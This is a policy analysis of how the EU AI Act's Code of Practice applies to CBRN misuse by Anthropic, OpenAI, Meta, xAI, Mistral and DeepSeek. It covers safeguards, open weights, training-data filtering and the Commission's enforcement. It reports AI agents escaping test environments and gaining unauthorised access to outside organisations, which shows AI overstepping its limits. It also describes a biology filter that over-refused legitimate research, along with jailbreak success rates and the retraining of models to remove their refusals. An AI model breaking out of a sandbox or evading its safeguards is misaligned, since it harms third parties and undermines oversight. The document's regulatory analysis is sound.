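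The Future of Life Institute has made the most systematic outside comparison of the companies' methods with the Code. It covers safeguards, how the companies find risks (*Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025) and who decides whether to release a model (*Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). These November 2025 comparisons used Anthropic's policy from May and OpenAI's from April, both of which predate the final Code. Three months after the duties began, neither company had rewritten its main policy to match the Code. In the institute's wider safety index that winter, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, but those grades cover much more than CBRN and do not measure compliance.

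A gap in a signatory's public policy does not prove a breach, because the Code lets a signatory keep its full Framework private, and compliance depends on what the company does rather than on what it publishes. But the Commission's first-year allowance for incomplete adherence ended in August 2026, so the same gaps now carry a greater legal risk.

### The complaint from biologists

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from researchers who learned that Fable's first safeguards would send questions on biology and chemistry to an older model. The restriction was more frustrating because Anthropic had promoted Fable as a tool for drug discovery.

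Anthropic estimated at launch that its safeguards would intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes users who never ask about biology, so it is a poor guide for biologists. Someone who works on proteins all day could trigger the safeguards in nearly every session.

Anthropic said it had expected many false alarms and accepted them because the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the filter. In biology, good and bad purposes can also look alike. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the microbe it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. A malicious user can describe a dangerous task as ordinary research.

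Anthropic then rewrote the rules from which the classifier learns, consulted experts and retrained it. Since the August 2026 update, Fable itself answers about 85% of the biology-related requests it would previously have rerouted. The change mainly benefits doctors and people asking about symptoms, test results or schoolwork. Fable still reroutes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic accepts that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

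The 85% figure does not show whether the new filter misses more dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the filter still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use content, but it doesn't give a rate. A regulator would need that rate, because a filter can always produce fewer false alarms by letting more requests through.

Anthropic's solution for professional scientists is vetted access. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic acknowledged that its most capable model was blocked for life science research and called an access programme one of its highest priorities. R&D World reported in September 2026 that the programme was open only by invitation, to selected American organisations, in partnership with the US government. European biologists were therefore subject to the restrictions before they had a way to get access. By November, organisations could apply to the programme.

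Vetted access will probably work best for large companies and universities, which have legal departments and recognised names. A retired virologist or a small charity studying a rare disease may find it harder to prove good intentions. The Code's recitals encourage safeguards that do not unduly reduce useful biomedical work. Fable's original filter, which blocked nearly everything for two months, was a reasonable temporary precaution for a new model, but it would be hard to defend by that standard as a permanent policy.

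OpenAI's approach of giving general explanations while withholding practical detail should cause fewer complaints from students and patients. It helps researchers less, because they usually need that detail.

### Did the law change what the companies do?

The dates suggest that the main safeguards came first:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | The three companies publish their first policies |
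| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic applies stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High |
| 1 August 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after a CBRN alert |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for model providers begin |
| December 2025 | Anthropic makes its Frontier Compliance Framework public |
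| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties |

All three companies took precautions against biological or CBRN risk before the Act required them to. This timing does not completely rule out the Act's influence, because the companies had seen drafts of the Code since November 2024 and could have been preparing for it. But the policies behind these precautions were older than the drafts. In a separate list of its commitments, Anthropic linked its pre-release testing to the G7's code of conduct and to promises that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

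When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, it described the mandatory Frameworks as building on its own policy. It praised the Code's transparency and singled out the assessment of CBRN risks, but wanted the rules to stay flexible. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025) notes that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had already committed to sign. OpenAI argued in its announcement that Europe should shift its focus from regulation to building. Google was the most reluctant of the three, and warned when it agreed to sign that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

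None of the three companies said the Code would force it to change how it handled biological misuse. The record supports the view that they already did what the Code requires, though companies have an interest in presenting new rules this way.

The Fable and Mythos split came later, and its cause is less clear. Anthropic explained the split by what the model could do, and it planned the initial deployment of Mythos 5 with the US government. A legal commentary on Mondaq observes that staged access, vetted users and monitoring are exactly what the EU's guidance suggests, but this does not show that the guidance caused the split. US policy has had a more visible effect on access. According to Anthropic's product page, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and the company restored it to a group of US organisations after export controls were lifted.

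The AI Act's effects are clearest in the companies' documents. Anthropic now describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that covers the EU Code, and names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in Europe. The framework also involves external evaluators. But Anthropic published it in December 2025 because a Californian law, SB 53, requires developers to publish such a document. The Code does not always require even a public summary, so Californian law has probably done more than the Code to inform European readers.

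A company can use one document to comply with both the AI Act and SB 53. The November version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how, and marks whether each passage comes from the Code, SB 53 or neither. The specific risk tiers are METR's own suggestions, because the Code requires tiers but does not prescribe where to set them. The Code therefore largely obliges a company to have the kind of CBRN thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written.

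The Code has had more effect on subjects the companies had neglected. In its 2026 system card, Anthropic measures Mythos 5.1 against a tier for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks. Anthropic's original policy did not cover that risk. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. The timing does not prove that the Code caused these changes, but it fits that explanation much better than it does for biology.

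For CBRN misuse, the law may be most valuable in keeping companies from weakening their commitments, since a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. *Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier Claude system card, says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, from February 2026, put less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic's August report lists another change, to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

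There are sensible reasons for such changes. For example, it was difficult to decide whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. But the Code still requires signatories to have measurable tiers for CBRN and to explain any change to the AI Office. Anthropic's compliance framework keeps the tiers. If commercial pressure led one of these companies to drop its biology safeguards, it would now have to justify that to a regulator that can fine it. In 2024 it would only have needed to publish a new version of its policy.

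That protection is untested, since all three companies have so far tended to add biological safeguards as their models improved. It would also extend beyond Europe if the companies used the same safeguards for all customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code might indicate the norms that will shape expectations for advanced AI worldwide. But much of the influence between the Code and these three companies has come from the companies' policies.

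## Meta, xAI and developers of downloadable models: refusal, partial signature and enforcement

Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Neither decision removed the duty to assess CBRN misuse, because that duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act. Misuse is harder to address once people have downloaded a model, because the provider then loses most of the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use for their leading chatbots.

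### Who has signed

The European Commission named 26 companies as the first signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). Several small firms later disappeared from the list, and by September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. The Commission listed xAI separately, as a signatory of the safety chapter only.

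Most of these companies probably have no duty to assess CBRN risk, since the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Black Forest Labs, for example, makes image generators. More importantly, Meta is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which all publish the weights of powerful models.

### Meta's refusal

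Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, the same day the Commission released its guidelines for model providers, according to PPC Land. Kaplan wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He did not mention CBRN misuse, but objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Like a group of large European companies, he feared that the rules would hold back AI in Europe.

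Kaplan's point about scope is partly right. Article 55 requires evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security, but it does not mention risk tiers or independent external evaluators. A court could decide that the Act requires less than the Code, but it is much less likely to decide that a provider can ignore chemical and biological attacks, which Meta's own policy already covered.

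That policy, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, described two outcomes Meta wanted to prevent: people with low or moderate skills obtaining known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, and highly skilled people obtaining biological weapons of high impact. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its attack scenarios. If a model gave significant uplift but not enough to carry out an attack, Meta would not release it.

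The word "uniquely" makes the first test hard to meet, because it excludes a model that gives an attacker no more help than a rival's model does. The Code's test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to an attack, which makes it harder to exclude a model on that ground. In April 2026 Meta replaced the policy with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which still covers chemical and biological risks and adds loss of control.

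*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Meta still had not signed the Code. But Meta has become more cautious about open-sourcing its models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and in April 2026 it released its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights.

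Older downloadable models are still in circulation. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Meta has until August 2027 to make the model comply with the Act, but it cannot change the copies that people already have.

### xAI's partial signature

On 31 July 2025 xAI announced that it supported AI safety and would sign the Code's safety chapter. It called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Because it did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, it has to show compliance in those areas another way. On CBRN misuse it has made the same commitments as OpenAI and Google. Its signatory status was unchanged in the Commission's list of September 2026.

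In August 2025 xAI published a Risk Management Framework that covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Its main criterion for release is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This criterion is clear, and an outsider with the same questions could check it. But it measures how often the model complies with dangerous requests, and the Code requires tiers based on what the model can do. A model could become far more knowledgeable and still pass, although each restricted answer it gave would be more useful to an attacker.

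An answer rate of one in 20 is also lenient toward a determined user. If each of 20 restricted questions had an independent 5% chance of being answered, the user would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). The framework also uses tests of biological knowledge, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so xAI has the data it would need to set tiers based on capability.

A refusal rate means very little once a model can be downloaded. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, an older model, so people who run it themselves can retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse.

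### Mistral and DeepSeek

Mistral AI, the leading French developer, signed the whole Code and publishes the weights of many of its models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Mistral's 2024 model Mistral Large 2 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If that is right, Mistral has released at least one downloadable model above the Act's threshold.

Mistral does not appear to have published CBRN thresholds like those of the larger American companies, and the Code does not always oblige it to. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI reported that, when testers attacked the models, two of Mistral's Pixtral models were 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous CBRN information than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Enkrypt sells AI security products, so it had a commercial interest in finding problems, and its ratio does not measure how much the answers would have helped anyone. Still, the result is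 a reminder that signing the Code commits a company to a process, and that we can infer little about a particular model from the signature.

DeepSeek has signed nothing, and Article 55 may not apply to its best-known models anyway. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

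6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the threshold. Newer Chinese models have probably used more compute, but an efficient developer can build a very capable model without triggering the presumption. Unless the Commission then designated the model based on its capabilities, DeepSeek would have no duty under the Act to assess CBRN misuse, whether or not it signed the Code.

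DeepSeek's safeguards give some reason for concern. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the safest DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The difference is too large to dismiss, although not all the requests were about weapons and the US government sees DeepSeek as a rival. The September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk, so the disagreement with Europe is mainly about duties rather than whether the danger exists.

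| Developer | The Code | Published policy on CBRN misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Refused | Chemical and biological risks |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | All four CBRN risks, with a limit on answers to restricted questions |
| Mistral AI | Signed in full | No comparable public thresholds known |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No comparable public thresholds known |

### What a provider loses when it publishes the weights

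A person who downloads a model can run it on a private computer, where the developer does not see the questions and has no account to close. If the developer discovers a dangerous weakness a month later, it can fix the copy on its own website but not the copies already downloaded.

| Protection | Model on the provider's computers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | The provider runs and improves them | The user can leave them out |
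| Training to refuse | Stays in place, though some prompts get round it | The user can train it away |
| Monitoring and account bans | Possible | Impossible |
| Correction of a weakness | Reaches everyone | Reaches only people who choose to update |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | Existing copies remain |
| Removal of dangerous material before training | Lasts | Lasts, unless somebody puts the knowledge back |

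Training a model to stop refusing requests takes far less computing than building one, and normally too little to make the person who does it a provider under the Commission's guidelines. Criminal law applies to someone who retrains a model to help them poison people, but the AI Act makes the original developer responsible for prevention, and the developer has to act before knowing who will download the model.

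In the invented example of Alder, good safeguards kept the expected number of successful attacks at 0.12 a year. If every attacker downloaded a copy and removed the safeguards, the figure would return to 0.30. If Alder's developer had instead removed enough dangerous material from the training data to halve the model's added help, each attacker's chance of success would be 0.2%. The expected number would then be 0.20 a year even without working safeguards, which is higher than for a well-guarded service but much lower than for an unfiltered download.

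### What the Code still asks of an open release

The Code does not ban open-weight models with systemic risk. Signatories must carry out the same assessment as for any other model, but several steps are more demanding for open-weight models.

The testers have to match the skill of the attackers in the provider's scenarios. Attackers who have the weights can retrain the model, so a serious assessment should include retraining it to be as dangerous as a realistic attacker could make it. The safety margin has to allow for people disabling the safeguards, so a provider of a downloadable model can hardly rely on refusals or filters and has to decide whether the risk would be acceptable without them.

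OpenAI came close to this procedure in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss models for download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI retrained the larger model to perform as well as possible at biology. The retrained model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's High threshold, and slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. OpenAI took these results as support for the release. The company designed and judged the test itself, but it was right to test how dangerous the model would be if someone removed its safeguards.

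Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them, so they can begin with a closed service, learn from its use and publish the weights later. After publication, they must still monitor and report, but they can do less with what they learn. Their Model Reports must explain what would undermine the case for accepting the risk. They can use that explanation to decide when to intervene if the model is closed, but once it has been downloaded, the explanation may only help them decide what to do differently next time.

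The Act's open-source exemption does not apply to providers of models with systemic risk. For other models, according to the law firm BCLP, it does not cover those released under a licence limited to research or non-commercial use.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard for open-weight models, because a user cannot recover something the model never learned just by removing its refusals. Researchers have tested this filtering properly only since 2025.

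For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats, with no measurable loss of other abilities. The reduction also withstood retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best earlier methods could resist.

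In the same experiments, a filtered model could still use the missing information when the researchers provided it. An attacker with a search tool and the right documents might therefore recover some of the help that filtering removed. This would be harder for a novice who does not know which documents to look for, so filtering probably protects better against novices than against experts.

Anthropic found a smaller effect in its own experiment, also from August 2025. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on harmful CBRN questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with little change elsewhere. The scores are low because the model was small. It is unclear how filtering would affect a leading model, which might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

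More recent work suggests that filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' knowledge of related subjects. In their largest models, filtered training needed about 7,000 times as much computing as ordinary training to reach the same medical ability. Even these models were tiny compared with those covered by Article 55. Nobody outside the big companies can afford to repeat the experiment at full scale.

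Filtering training data seems less effective for specialised biology models. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. Black and colleagues (2025) reported that further training on virus data restored part of the missing ability. This result may differ from that of *Deep Ignorance* because genetic databases are public and a specialised model needs less data to learn a narrow subject.

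This research suggests that open-weight developers can do something to limit misuse, though it doesn't justify treating a filtered model as safe by default. Filtering is inexpensive, still works after someone removes the model's refusals, and leaves the model as good as before for most users. It makes the model less useful to virologists and others whose legitimate work needs the missing knowledge, but a developer could offer them a separate model with checked access.

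### The case for openness

Downloadable models have substantial benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an American company. Researchers can inspect the weights, repeat each other's experiments and look for weaknesses that the developer missed or did not disclose. Smaller firms and poorer countries can also build on advanced AI without depending on a few suppliers who can raise prices or cut off access. European governments worry about that dependence too.

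Defenders of openness also ask how much risk a release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics should compare an open model with the internet and other existing tools, and found that research on misuse had mostly failed to do so. In July 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to keep watching for new risks.

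The comparison is fair, and uplift trials use the same one, but it can mislead when developers repeat it. If ten successive releases each raised an attacker's chance of success by only 10%, the chance would end up 2.6 times as high (1.1^10), even though no single developer had made a significant difference. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

The evidence from 2024 is also too old to settle the question for models from late 2026, which are much better at biology. The benefits of most open models still clearly outweigh the CBRN risk. But the case for openly releasing a model is weak if tests show that it is dangerous without its safeguards, because a filtered version could provide most of the benefits later and a mistaken release cannot be undone.

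### What a non-signatory must do

Meta still has to show how it meets Article 55. The European Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

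A gap analysis for CBRN misuse would have to cover radiological and nuclear risks, which the chemical and biological thresholds in Meta's 2025 policy left out. Meta could argue that its models add no significant radiological or nuclear risk, or that a different method works as well as the Code's. Refusing to sign therefore gives a company more freedom to argue, but its measures are still assessed against the Code.

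A company could instead try to stay out of the EU. Meta's Llama 4 licence grants no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. This exclusion may affect who counts as the provider when a European firm uses the model in a product. It does not stop an attacker in Europe from obtaining a copy, and someone planning an attack there could also download the model elsewhere.

### The Commission's powers

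The Commission can first request information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can issue a second request and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how a provider must give access and how a company under investigation can see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

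Commentators disagree about how much further the Commission can go. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The information site Compliance Hub lists restriction and withdrawal among the powers. The text of Article 93 supports the second view, since it lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell still has a practical point, because the Commission enforces such a request mainly by fining a provider that refuses.

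The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The fine for a minor breach should be much lower than the maximum.

These powers suit a closed service better than a downloadable model. The AI Office can easily download and evaluate an open-weight model, but a recall would achieve little because the provider couldn't remove copies from other websites and private computers. A fine may also be difficult to collect from a developer with no offices or income in Europe. The Commission's best opportunity to prevent misuse of open weights is before release, when it often has the least information.

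Staffing will limit what the AI Office can do. Soares reports that it had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission had proposed adding 38 staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few most capable developers. She suggested starting with areas such as cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks because there had been no visible "warning shot".

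### The first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative.

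Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. All the safety questions concern measures that providers need against CBRN misuse, although none of the published topics is specifically about weapons.

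The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic concern incidents during model testing, not deliberate CBRN misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A Claude model from Anthropic later turned out to have gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control.

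Stanciuc reported that by early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU. Nobody had asked the agents to attack these organisations, so the cases belong under loss of control and cyber offence, two of the Code's other specified risks. They are relevant to CBRN misuse because of the legal argument they have prompted.

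### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, which Technology's Legal Edge quotes, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that their agents escaped during such activities and that the Act did not yet apply.

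One reply is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches other companies' systems is arguably no longer confined to a laboratory, even if nobody planned it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. However, "testing in real-world conditions" more naturally describes a test designed to take place there.

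Another reply is that the company was already using the model, not just testing it. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market. They include using it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, and warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act.

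*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, examines at length the arguments for and against applying the Act to internal use. Apollo Research's summary, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), treats the question as open but favours covering internal use. On this view, a model counts as placed on the market once the company builds it into a system that its own staff use. A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers only models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. By analogy with EU chemicals law, the exemption would not cover research aimed at developing a product.

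This interpretation relies heavily on Recital 97, which exempts models that companies use purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission told MLex that internal use "might" amount to market placement and that it would assess each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty.

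For CBRN misuse, the answer matters less if the company eventually releases the model, because the exemption does not let a provider sell an untested chatbot. A signatory has to complete its assessment before release, and a non-signatory could hardly show that it had assessed the risks without testing for them.

The scope of the exemption could matter a great deal for a model that stays inside the company. Testers need versions with few safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is, and those versions would be especially useful to a dishonest employee or a thief. If the exemption covers them completely, the Act imposes no duty to protect them until release, by which time someone may have stolen the weights. If a company keeps its best biology model in-house but uses it to design medicines for customers, the Act should apply, because that looks like a process essential to a service. If its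 scientists use the same model only to study how proteins fold, the exemption for scientific research probably applies, although theft would be just as dangerous.

The better reading is that ordinary experiments are exempt but regular internal use of a finished model is not. This reading gives the exemption a purpose without letting a company avoid Article 55 for years by never releasing a model to the public. A court might decide otherwise, and Lagodinsky has said the Act would need updating if the exemption proved too broad.

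Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If an employee used an unreleased model to prepare a poisoning, it could be similarly unclear whether the provider had to report it, and the AI Office might learn about it from the police or the newspapers instead.

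By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine, a formal proceeding, an order to withdraw a model or any other enforcement action over chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. It may have raised the subject privately, since requests for information and Model Reports are largely confidential.
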